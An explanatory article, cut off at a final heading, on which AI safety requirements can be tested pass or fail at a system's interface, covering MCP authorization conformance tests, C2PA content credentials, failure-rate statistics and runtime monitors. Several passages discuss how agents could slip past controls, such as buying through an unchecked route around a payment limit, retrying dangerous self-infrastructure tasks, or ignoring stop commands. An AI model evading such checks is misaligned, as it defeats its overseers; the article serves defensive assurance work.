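# AI safety requirements that can be tested pass or fail at the interface

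## What an interface requirement is and how a conformance test works

Some safety requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are easier to test than others. For example, a server may be required to refuse any request without an access token, a string of characters showing that a user or organisation has granted a piece of software limited access to an account. A tester can check this within seconds by sending a request without a token and reading the reply. The rule that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) must not help with fraud cannot be tested this way. Fraud takes many forms and often looks like ordinary business correspondence, and an agent that refuses a thousand fraudulent requests may comply with the next.

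The token rule is an interface requirement, which is a rule about the messages, files or records a system must produce, accept or refuse at its boundary. The fraud rule concerns a behavioural property, which is a claim about what an AI system will or will not do across the situations it meets. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, offers a practical way to tell the two apart. MCP's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* (SEPs are proposals to change the standard) requires a test only if a change affects behaviour that a correctly built counterpart can detect. This behaviour consists of messages, side effects such as status codes and redirects, and, for programs on the same machine, their output and exit codes. It excludes a program's inner workings and how it displays a result on a screen.

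### From a clause to a verdict

A conformance test gives a product predetermined inputs and compares its outputs with the requirements of a written specification. Gray, Goldfine and colleagues write in *Conformance Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that there can be no conformance testing if the specification contains no criteria for conformance. Engineers can still measure a product's speed or robustness without such criteria.

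Specification writers use a few capitalised words to show how binding each clause is. Bradner (1997) defined these words for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows a maker to depart from the clause for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional feature. Bradner asked writers to use these words sparingly, where they are needed to make products work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm.

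The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional in its *Authorization* specification, but a server that supports it MUST answer an invalid or expired token with status code 401, the web's standard code for "Unauthorized". The same code applies when a request lacks the authorization it needs. MCP borrows most of these rules from OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another. Hardt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, adds that the reply to a request without credentials MUST include a `WWW-Authenticate` header, which specifies the kind of credential the server accepts. For an expired token, Hardt's draft has SHOULD where MCP has MUST, so a server that answers with some other error code might conform to OAuth and still fail under MCP.

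The tester must also decide which program to test. When an agent gains access to an account, a client asks on the agent's behalf, an authorization server issues the token, and an MCP server holds the data. pcarleton (2026), a contributor to MCP's conformance suite, proposed a set of checks for the MCP server alone. The proposal includes a fake authorization server so that developers can test their MCP servers without setting up a real authorization server.

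A test case is a single input together with the output that the specification requires. One clause usually needs several:

| Request the tester sends | Required response |
|---|---|
| No token | Code 401 with a `WWW-Authenticate` header |
| An expired token | Code 401 |
| A valid token for a different server | Code 401 |
| A valid token placed in the web address, where OAuth forbids it | The same refusal as for no token |
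| A valid token for this server, in the proper header | The server carries out the request |

A test suite needs at least one request that the server must accept. Otherwise, a server that refused everything would earn a perfect score. Gray and colleagues therefore describe a test suite as a collection of legal and illegal inputs, and *Conformance Testing*, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers expected and invalid behaviour.

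The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an observed output is correct. For a request with no token, it might require a 401 status code and a `WWW-Authenticate` header of type Bearer. An oracle can easily be too strict. The Model Context Protocol (2026) allows a server to direct clients to its authorization server either by putting a web address in that header or by publishing a document at a standard location. One of pcarleton's proposed checks looks for the address in the header. If a suite counted a missing address as a failure, it would reject servers that had correctly published the document instead. MCP's maintainers have a rule that when a test conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails and the test is considered a bug.

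ETSI recognises the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. A server passes if it answers the request without a token with code 401 and the right header, and fails if it sends the file. If the network connection drops before the server replies, the verdict is inconclusive, because the tester has learned nothing about the clause and has to run the case again. SHOULD clauses fit these verdicts less well. Under the OAuth draft, a server SHOULD NOT add an error code when the request contained no credentials at all. MCP's suite treats a departure from a SHOULD clause as a warning, and a MAY clause needs no check.

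A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Gray and colleagues call the method falsification testing, because one wrong output proves that a product does not conform, while any number of right outputs can still miss an error on an input that nobody tried. For example, a server may refuse requests without a token at ten addresses but accept them at an eleventh, where a programmer forgot the check. Testing a larger and more varied set of inputs gives more confidence that the product conforms.

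The verdict on a whole run also needs careful reading, because a successful run can include failed tests. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes a tool that connects to a running server as a client would, sends requests, captures the responses and records a pass or fail for each check. Developers can give the tool a list of failures they already know about. The run then succeeds as long as nothing outside the list fails, which helps developers catch new errors.

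### Testing, self-attestation and certification

After a product is tested, someone must decide whether the results are sufficient to show that it conforms and, if they are, issue a statement saying so. Standards bodies call this separate step attestation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a later NIST guide, distinguishes attestations by their source. A manufacturer's own statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity, and a statement from an organisation independent of both manufacturer and user is a certification. A manufacturer can base its declaration on an outside laboratory's report. If no outsider has tested the product and only the manufacturer attests that it conforms, the statement is a self-attestation.

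Carnahan and Phelps consider suppliers' declarations suitable where a nonconforming product would do little damage, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. Certification may give more confidence because the certifier must be free of commercial pressure. But according to the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced on Gaia-X's *Attestation* page, an attestation carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. A product can also be certified despite errors. Gray and colleagues explain that some issuers certify only products without errors, while others list the errors and leave buyers to judge them. A third group might certify a product for two years if it made no errors and for one year if it made some.

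Real schemes often fall between these categories. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* grades the official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build MCP products. An SDK's maintainers run the conformance suite, publish the results and assess their own SDK, then a working group within the MCP project assigns the tier. The top tier requires passing 100% of the applicable tests and the next tier 80%, but the pass rate can't be used to tell whether a second-tier SDK's failures concern security. Makers outside the official scheme can run the suite too. One small software project did so in August 2026 and recorded its results in a file called *Conformance evidence*, which opens with the caution that they are "reproducible evidence, not certification".

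The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, runs a programme with more outside involvement. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends that buyers choose products from its public list because a listing is an independent signal of correct implementation. C2PA does decide which products to list, but its evidence at first came from the applicants, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk on the programme. The summary also records a plan to move towards independent attestation.

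### Five tools that recur

Many interface requirements concern files and records that reach the recipient through other people. Five tools, most of them cryptographic, let the recipient check a file or record without having to trust everyone who handled it.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel or letter gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A recipient who has a reliable copy of the original hash can therefore detect any alteration, but can't tell from the hash who made it.

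A digital signature links the content to an identity. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the content's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content, but it is not evidence that the content is true, since a camera can also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

The recipient still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular organisation or product. Recipients then have to trust the issuer, so they keep a trust list of issuers whose signatures they accept. C2PA (2025) notes that this arrangement has been used for decades in web browsers and in the European Union's trust lists. C2PA's list is open to any certificate authority that meets its published policy.

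An issuer may need to revoke a certificate because a key has leaked or a maker has turned out to be dishonest. Revoking a certificate means announcing, before it expires, that it is no longer valid. This works only if recipients check for revocations, so a specification has to require both the announcement and the check.

Revocation also casts doubt on everything the maker signed before the key leaked. A trusted timestamp helps to resolve that doubt. An outside service signs the hash of a file together with the current time, which gives what C2PA calls "proof of existence" at that moment. If the timestamp on a signed picture predates the theft of the key, the thief cannot have made the signature. The timestamp shows only that the file existed by that time, not when someone took the picture.

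### Four families of interface requirement

Content credentials are signed records, attached to media files, of who or what made and edited them. C2PA, which writes the specification, calls a product that writes and signs credentials a generator product, and one that reads and checks them a validator product. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page, a conforming validator has to reach the correct result for each file, so testers can give it intact, altered and badly signed files and check its results. C2PA's conformance programme began in 2025, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the schemes that check whether Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices work together.

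An AI label is a notice telling people that a machine generated what they are seeing or hearing. A mark is a machine-readable sign of the same fact. It can be in the data attached to a file or, as a watermark, in the picture or sound itself. Legislators, such as those in the European Union, China and California, write the rules on labels and marks but usually leave the technical format to others. Labelling is a familiar subject for conformity assessment. Carnahan and Phelps note that US law counts marking and labelling requirements for products as standards.

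Event logs are automatic, time-ordered records of what a system received, did and returned. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in this logging for the system's lifetime. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. For most systems, the article states the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring products after sale, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. It is the job of standards bodies to supply the detail a tester needs. These are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) internationally, and CEN and CENELEC in Europe.

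An authorization flow is the exchange of messages by which a user or organisation grants software limited access to an account. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows an assistant whose user has asked for a document from a company's file store. The assistant first requests the document without a token and receives the 401 refusal, which points it to the authorization server. The user approves the access there, and the assistant obtains a token that works only for this file store and only within a stated scope, the list of actions the token permits. It then repeats its request with the token. The MCP project assembles its rules for agents from ten other specifications, most of them written by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind OAuth. New rules also come from the IETF. Its OAuth group drafted a method for companies to manage such access centrally,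 and the MCP project adopted it as an extension, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026). Because OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, a test has to state which version it follows.

### Two kinds of harm

Most of these requirements address accountability harm, which is harm that arises or persists because no one can establish what happened, which system did it or who is responsible. For example, a company may find that an agent has deleted customer records but be unable to tell which agent did it or who gave it permission. Or a candidate may say a recording is fake, and voters cannot trace its origin. Signed records, logs and tokens supply the missing facts if they are accurate and someone checks them.

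Interface requirements are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or of lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A content credential does not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A permission check can limit which accounts and tools an agent reaches, but the agent can still do damage with permissions it properly holds. Dissanayaka points out that when an agent requests wider access, OAuth can establish that the grant is valid but not whether the agent should have sought it.

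Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the same gap with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because a pot that passes every test may still have a dangerous heating element. When an AI system passes at the interface, we still have to ask how much safety the pass delivers and how much has to come from evidence about the system's behaviour.

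## Deciding whether a requirement can be tested pass or fail

A requirement often starts as a sentence in a law, a contract or a company policy, such as "the system must keep records of its actions" or "the assistant must not mislead customers". Before writing a test, someone has to decide whether the sentence can support a pass or fail verdict at all. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Can a tester see the outcome at the interface?
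2. Does a written test oracle say which outcomes are correct?
3. Do the inputs fall into classes that the product treats alike?
4. Does repeating a test give the same verdict?
5. Does a pass still hold when an adversary picks the inputs?

If nobody can see the outcome or say which outcomes are correct, the requirement needs rewriting before anyone can test it. Sometimes the outcome is clear, but the inputs do not fall into classes, the verdict changes from one run to the next, or an adversary can find exceptions. Testers can then measure only how often the product fails on the inputs they try.

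### Outcomes a tester can see

A tester watches a product for a limited time, so a failure has to show up within that time. A tester can't fail a server under the rule "the server must eventually delete a file when its owner asks", because a file that is still there after a week might be deleted tomorrow. Replacing "eventually" with "within 24 hours" lets the tester fail the server if the file is still there after 24 hours.

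Leslie Lamport described the distinction behind this example in 1977. In the technical sense, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. For example, a server that has sent a file to a stranger cannot take it back. A rule is a liveness property if every finite opening part can be continued into a run that satisfies the rule, so no finite test can show a violation.

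Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Answer every request correctly" splits into "never give a wrong answer" and "eventually answer". A requirement writer can test the first part as written and make the second testable by adding a deadline.

Some failures show up only when a tester compares runs. Suppose an AI assistant serves two rival builders and must not let one builder's files affect its answers to the other. It advises one of them to bid $40,000 for a job. It may have worked out the figure itself or taken it from the other builder's files, and the transcript would look the same either way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a rule about the whole set of a system's possible runs. This definition also covers ordinary rules about single runs, so only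 some hyperproperties require a comparison. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists robustness among the requirements that do.

In principle, a tester can still check the builders' case by running the assistant twice, changing only the first builder's files, and comparing what the second builder receives. This works only if the tester can switch off the assistant's randomness, which could also cause a difference. Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if some fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of that many copies running side by side. No fixed number of runs can expose a violation of a limit on the average response time over all runs, because enough fast runs could still bring the average down.

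### A written rule for correct outputs

A network protocol's specification can itself serve as the test oracle. Tretmans's *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* presents a theory of testing for products that exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings and can accept any input at any time. Under the conformance rule from this line of work, called ioco (input-output conformance), a product conforms if, after every sequence of messages the specification allows, it produces only outputs the specification permits at that point. Silence counts as an output, so a server fails if it sends nothing when the specification requires a 401 refusal. In practice, the tester waits for a fixed time before recording silence.

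The rule "the assistant must not mislead customers" doesn't specify which outputs are permitted, so two lawyers could read the same reply about a refund and disagree about whether it misleads. A company can ask a panel of people, or another AI model, to grade the replies, but a different panel might grade them differently. A tester can check a narrower rule, such as "the reply must state the refund deadline in the customer's contract", by comparing the reply with the contract.

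### Inputs that fall into classes

Tretmans gave a method for generating tests from a specification and proved that the resulting suite is sound (no conforming product fails a test) and exhaustive (every nonconforming product fails at least one).

An exhaustive suite is usually infinite, though. A client might send any number of valid requests before its token expires, and a server could fail after any of them. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, note that the usual generation methods may produce complete suites but do not bound the amount of testing.

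To finish in finite time, testers make assumptions about the product. They may assume that it has at most a certain number of internal states, so that very long input sequences reveal nothing that shorter ones don't. They may also assume that it treats all inputs in a class alike. For example, a server normally decides whether a token has expired by comparing two times, so a token that expired an hour ago and one that expired last year go through the same line of code. One test can therefore cover both, and the tester spends the remaining effort on the edge of the class, using a token that expires at the exact second of the request.

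Testers can't assume that a language model will treat similar inputs alike, because it computes each reply from the whole text it is given. A new wording, another language or a long earlier conversation can change the result. Testers can sort requests for help with fraud into topics such as fake invoices and stolen cards, but refusing one request doesn't show that the model will refuse the others in that topic.

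### Repeats and clean records

A server that refuses an expired token once should refuse it every time, and if it doesn't, the tester has found a bug. But AI models often choose their words partly at random, so it is normal for a test's result to change between runs, and a single run is only a sample. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which an ordinary request would lead an agent across a safety boundary, therefore runs each task five times and counts it as safe only if all five attempts are free of violations. An agent that behaves safely in 90% of attempts, independently each time, would have five clean attempts only 59% of the time.

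When verdicts vary, the tester needs statistics. Suppose a product fails on a fraction *p* of inputs and the tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3/*n*. If the tester sees no failures, 3/*n* is therefore the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

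| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate the record supports |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Below 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate just under 0.1%, which would mean almost a thousand failures a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. More common failures take fewer trials to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if certification requires passing 299 prompts without a failure, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of being certified. AdvBench, an existing test set, has 520 prompts, which is enough for this test. The paper also shows how to compute, before testing starts, the lowest failure rate that a given number of prompts can test for.

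The formula holds only if the trials are independent and the inputs resemble those the product will meet in use. Testing 3,000 office requests in English supports no bound for requests in Hindi. Repeating the same task 3,000 times is also no substitute for testing 3,000 different tasks, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against using such counts directly as independent trials. It also points out that a developer who reports a failure rate of 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, has not shown that there were no failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials become 0% when rounded to a whole percentage.

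A low success rate per attempt can also become a high risk over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps, such as setting up their own computing infrastructure. An evaluation in which every attempt fails is evidence about single attempts, but an agent in use may try many times. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would be 63%. The agent's chances are higher if it keeps its progress, because it can then retry a failed step without starting over.

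### An adversary who picks the inputs

The 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate over randomly drawn inputs, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to help with fraud. A random test of 3,000 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker can search for such a prompt, learn from each refusal and publish the one that works.

An attacker can also choose any input to an interface check, but all inputs in the same class should get the same result. A correct validator product detects any alteration to a signed picture, unless the attacker has the signing key. The attacker is better off looking for a route without the check, such as a server address where a programmer forgot to add it. An access rule withstands an attacker only if every route to the data runs the same check, so testers should ask the maker how the product ensures this.

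### Eight requirements sorted

The table applies the five questions to eight requirements, starting with the easiest to test.

| Requirement | Visible at the interface? | Written oracle? | Input classes? | Same verdict on repeat? | Survives an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server refuses requests without a token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every route has the check |
| A validator product reports a changed pixel in a signed picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the signing key |
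| An image generator attaches a signed AI mark to every file it exports | Yes | Yes, once the rule names a format | Yes, by file type and export route | Yes | Yes at export, though others can strip the mark later |
| An event log records every tool an agent uses | Yes, if the tester sees both the log and the tools | Yes, once the rule lists the fields | Yes, by tool and result | Yes | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the log |
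| An agent stops on command | Partly | Only with a deadline | Only for a fixed signal | Yes, if an outside program stops it | Yes, if the agent cannot block that program |
| An assistant discloses that it is an AI when asked | Yes | Partly | No | Not reliably | No |
| An assistant keeps one customer's data out of its answers to another | Only by comparing runs | Yes | No | Only with randomness off | No |
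| An agent never helps with fraud | Partly | No | No | No | No |

"Stops on command" is borderline because it doesn't define the command or what counts as stopping. The command might be a button that sends a fixed signal, or a user typing "hang on, leave that for now". The agent might stop sending messages while a job it started on another computer keeps running. A testable version would specify the signal, the deadline and what has to stop: "within two seconds of the stop signal, the agent sends no further requests to any tool, and every job it started has ended". If an outside program carries out the command, the tester can try it while the agent is idle, busy or waiting for a reply. If the model itself has to read the command and comply, the test measures the model's behaviour.

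A tester can check in seconds whether an assistant follows the disclosure rule when asked "Are you an AI?" But people also ask whether there is "a real person there", or put the question to a character they have asked the assistant to play in a game. The rule's author would have to decide which of these count as asking, and the assistant would then have to recognise them in any wording. A notice at the top of every chat avoids this problem because it appears whether or not anyone asks. However, a user who starts to wonder halfway through a long conversation may have forgotten the notice, and the assistant could still deny being an AI.

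### Moving the check outside the model

The notice is an example of a general method. The requirement writer finds an event that must happen for the harm to occur, then puts a check on that event in a component the agent does not control. The check can use only information available to that component. For example, "the purchasing agent will not overspend" is a claim about behaviour, with endless possible inputs and no agreed way to decide whether the agent passed. Overspending requires a payment, so a company can instead have its payment service reject orders above 100 dollars. A tester can check this without the agent by sending the service orders for 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01 dollars, then trying a negative amount and a foreign currency.

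Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies the rules such a component can enforce. His monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to take a forbidden one. The monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do next or would have done in another run, so it can enforce only safety properties. Access control is a safety property because the forbidden step is visible as soon as the program attempts it.

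A ban on leaks can't be tested pass or fail on a single run, because a leak is defined by comparing runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example is a two-state machine that lets a program send messages until it reads a file, then blocks all sending. This rule stops an agent from emailing the contents of a confidential file it has read, but it also blocks harmless emails.

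A rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, and a tester with a clock can detect a violation. But a monitor can't enforce the time limit, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. For the same reason, an outside program can enforce only part of a stop command. It can block messages to guarantee that none leave the agent after the deadline, but it can't ensure that the agent will finish undoing a half-completed database change in time.

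Enforcement also depends on how the company builds the check. The monitor has to detect every relevant step, be able to prevent it, and be protected from tampering by the program. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. If the purchasing agent also has a company credit card number, it can buy from a website that never contacts the payment service. The 100-dollar limit will then pass every test even though it doesn't apply to those purchases.

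Even a well-built limit covers less than the company originally wanted. The company wanted the agent to spend no more than a purchase was worth, but the payment service can't judge worth. It will accept 90 dollars for software that nobody needs and refuse 150 dollars for a part that would restart a factory. Unless it also keeps a running total, it will accept ten orders of 99 dollars. The limit also can't make the agent buy the right things, or anything at all. Schneider shows the same for a seller who has already been paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

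The company also learns nothing about the agent's judgement. If it later lets the agent sign contracts, the clean record at the payment service is no evidence about what the agent will sign, so the company needs a new check at the signing interface. The payment check does limit the size of each loss through the payment service, even when the agent makes a mistake or someone deceives it.

### Ordinary software has endless inputs too

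A sceptic could object that these distinctions make ordinary software seem more testable than it is. A web server can receive endlessly many different requests, its code contains undiscovered bugs, and programmers sometimes break the assumption that all inputs in a class are handled the same way. On this view, a conformance test samples behaviour just as an evaluation of a language model does.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers looking only at the software's inputs and outputs would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,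 returned to the problem two decades after their own early work and found that their basic conclusion still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the remaining doubt then shifted to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle were correct. A conformance suite that runs for an afternoon therefore can't justify a claim that a system's probability of failure is one in a billion.

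Testers of an interface check usually have more evidence than the test results. The payment limit, for example, compares two numbers. An engineer can read that code, confirm that every order passes through it, and in some cases prove that it is correct for all amounts. The tests then check an understanding of the product that other evidence already supports. Nobody can yet read a large language model's parameters and confirm that it will refuse every fraudulent request. Littlewood and Strigini treat proofs and good engineering practice as evidence that software has no faults, which is a different claim from saying that it rarely fails. They also reject any fixed limit on what engineers can show, because safety software ranges from a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system to vast air traffic control networks.

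Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion target falls to 16 days. They add that judging whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Comparing a status code with a specification takes almost no time, but deciding whether an agent's email helped a fraudster may take an expert an hour.

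The objection is strongest against large, complicated interface software. A validator product must parse pictures, sound and video in many formats before it can check a signature, and a bug in that code can affect a file in a way that no class in the test suite covers. Its makers have reason to add other methods to the conformance suite, such as feeding the product millions of randomly damaged files. Checking a 100-dollar limit, by contrast, takes little more than a handful of test orders and a careful reading of the code.

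## Certifying a product under the C2PA programme and reading the credential it signs

A validator product can check some parts of a content credential, but it can only display the rest. Suppose an engineer photographs a flooded underpass with a phone whose camera app signs every picture, and a newspaper crops and publishes the photograph. A reader who opens the published file in a validator product can see a time, a location and a list of edits. How much the reader should trust each entry depends on the structure of the credential and on how C2PA approved the products that signed it.

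### Inside a signed photograph

C2PA calls each statement about a file an assertion. The camera app might write one assertion with the phone's model and location and another with a thumbnail of the picture. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard credential to include an assertion about actions, which records whether the product created the file or opened an existing one. For a new picture, this assertion also gives the type of source, such as a camera or a generative AI model.

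The app lists its assertions in a claim, which also names the app, and then signs the claim. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest, which is commonly known as a "content credential". The phone stores the manifest inside the JPEG file.

One assertion ties the manifest to the picture by recording a hash of the file, which a validator product can compute again and compare with the recorded one. The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is part of the file and writing the hash into it would change the result. The assertion therefore lists byte ranges to leave out, normally just the space the manifest occupies. Anyone can alter bytes in an excluded range without changing the hash, so a tester should check that the ranges don't include any of the picture.

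The app's certificate will eventually expire, so the app can get a trusted timestamp from a time-stamping authority. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a validator product can then confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if it has since expired or been revoked. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones create timestamps without a connection. A secure part of the phone runs a clock that the user can't set and that keeps time offline as long as the phone stays on. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites the software maker Camera Bits as saying that most cameras that sign photographs still leave out the timestamp.

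When the newspaper crops the photograph, its editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash. The program keeps the phone's manifest and refers to the original photograph as an ingredient, C2PA's word for earlier content that went into a file. A validator product can still check the phone's signature, but it can't compare the phone's hash with the original picture, because the published file lacks the part the newspaper cut off. C2PA's *FAQs* explains that without the original, a reader can confirm only that the editing program checked it at the time.

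### From application to signing certificate

The maker of the camera app starts by sending C2PA an expression of interest. The remaining steps are a legal agreement, an intake form, an assessment and an update to C2PA's lists (Perry and Scouten, 2025, *C2PA & CAWG*). The agreement commits the maker to the programme's rules and sets out how to resolve disputes.

During the assessment, the maker has to show that the app formats manifests correctly, follows C2PA's certificate policy and creates credentials as the specification requires. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the maker does this with diagrams, documentation and answers to questions from the programme's staff. C2PA also publishes test files that makers can try their products on.

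A generator product also needs a security architecture document, in which its maker describes how the product generates and stores its keys, which other systems it relies on, and how it prevents misuse. Perry and Scouten list the threats C2PA considered. An attacker could steal a signing key or use a fake copy of the app to request a certificate from an issuer. An attacker could also change the picture or its assertions before the app signs them, and the signature would then protect the altered version.

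If the assessment succeeds, C2PA adds the app to its public list, which shows the types of media the approval covers and the highest assurance level the app can claim. C2PA also sends the maker a conformance letter. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL.com, the maker then sends the letter and a public key to an approved issuer, which verifies the company's identity and the product before it issues a signing certificate. SSL.com's free plan includes one Level 1 certificate, valid for a year, and 10,000 timestamps a year.

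C2PA's Conformance Explorer website lists the currently approved products and issuers. The issuers include SSL.com, Google and, since April 2026, the video security company Irdeto (2026). A company can join the coalition without submitting any product for assessment, so membership doesn't mean that a company or its products are on these lists. In July 2026, C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reported more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates.

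### What the assurance levels cover

An assurance level measures how well a generator product protects its signing. SSL.com's guide describes Level 1 as the more flexible of the two levels. Level 2 requires the product to keep its keys in secure hardware and to supply "dynamic" evidence, which is fresh proof of its condition, when it requests a certificate.

Lynch and Hanna explain how the Pixel 10's camera app reached Level 2. A security chip in the phone generates the signing key and keeps it on the chip. The phone sends Google's certificate authority a statement, backed by the same hardware, that the key is in the chip. The statement also shows that the phone started an approved version of Android, how recently it received security updates, and which app asked for the key. Google issues a certificate only if all of these details pass its checks. A forger therefore can't easily copy the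 key to a laptop and sign fake pictures with it.

The issuer writes the level into the signing certificate, where any validator product can read it. A particular copy of an app may have a lower level than the maximum on C2PA's list, so a reader should check the certificate in the file.

Different people examine different parts of the evidence:

| What someone needs to know | Evidence | Who examines it |
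|---|---|---|
| Does the product follow the specification? | The maker's statement and documents | C2PA's programme staff |
| Does it protect its keys? | The maker's security architecture document | C2PA's programme staff |
| Is the company what it says it is? | Business registration and contact details | The certificate issuer |
| At Level 2, are the phone and app genuine? | A statement backed by the phone's hardware | The certificate issuer |

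The answers in the top two rows began as self-attestation. Scott Perry, who helped C2PA design the programme, said shortly before its launch that it did not yet have a way to hold companies to the specification, according to ToIP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). In November 2025, Perry and Scouten still described the programme as an interim version based on self-assertion. They listed independent attestation and four assurance levels for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark beside the date. C2PA's *FAQs* describes listed products as "vetted", and Wondrasek goes further, calling them independently verified. A review of the maker's own documents is weaker evidence than an outside test, so a buyer who needs an outside test should ask the maker for a laboratory's report.

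### Two trust lists

Before the programme existed, C2PA used an interim trust list to decide which signers its Verify website recognised. It froze that list on 1 January 2026 and now adds issuers only to its official list. Issuers on the official list may certify only products that C2PA has approved. Since July 2025, their certificates have also carried a marking that limits their use to signing content credentials.

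If a camera signed a picture while its interim certificate was valid, C2PA will always consider the picture valid under its legacy trust model. If the picture has no trusted timestamp, the reader can't confirm when the camera signed it, and may find it hard to tell whether the certificate was valid then. Validator products don't have to accept the interim list, but those that do must show which list a signer is on, so that readers don't mistake an early signer for a product that went through the programme.

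The Verify website was still checking files against the interim trust list after C2PA froze it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. The website could therefore have failed to recognise a newly approved product. A contract or test for credentials should specify the trust list as well as the version of the specification.

### Reading one credential line by line

The table shows what a reader might find in the newspaper's file, using invented details.

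| Line in the credential | Status | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the file | Proved | Nobody has altered the covered bytes since the editing program signed them |
| Valid signature, with a certificate from an issuer on the official list | Proved | A key certified for this editing program signed the claim |
| Assurance level: 1 | Proved that the issuer wrote it | The protection itself rests on the maker's evidence |
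| Timestamp: 3 November 2026, 09:40 | Proved, if the reader trusts the time-stamping authority | The signature existed by that time |
| Action: cropped | Asserted by the editing program | The program recorded a crop and no other edit |
| Ingredient: a photograph signed by a phone's camera app | Signature proved, match with the original asserted | The app signed a photograph, and the editing program recorded that it was intact |
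| Source: digital camera | Asserted by the camera app | The app recorded a capture from its camera |
| Location: Mill Lane underpass | Asserted by the camera app | The phone recorded these coordinates |
| Photographer | Not addressed | Nothing |
| The newspaper's caption | Not addressed | Nothing |

The proofs assume that the private keys have stayed secret and that the issuers did their checks. Relying on an assertion also means assuming that the product recorded the facts correctly. For example, if someone feeds the phone a false satellite signal, the app will sign the wrong location, and the signature will still be valid.

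The assertions are still worth reading because the signer can't easily change them later. If the engineer's employer disputes where the phone was, the credential shows what the app recorded at the time. The certificate also identifies the product, so C2PA can remove that product from the list if its records turn out to be false.

### A valid credential on a false scene

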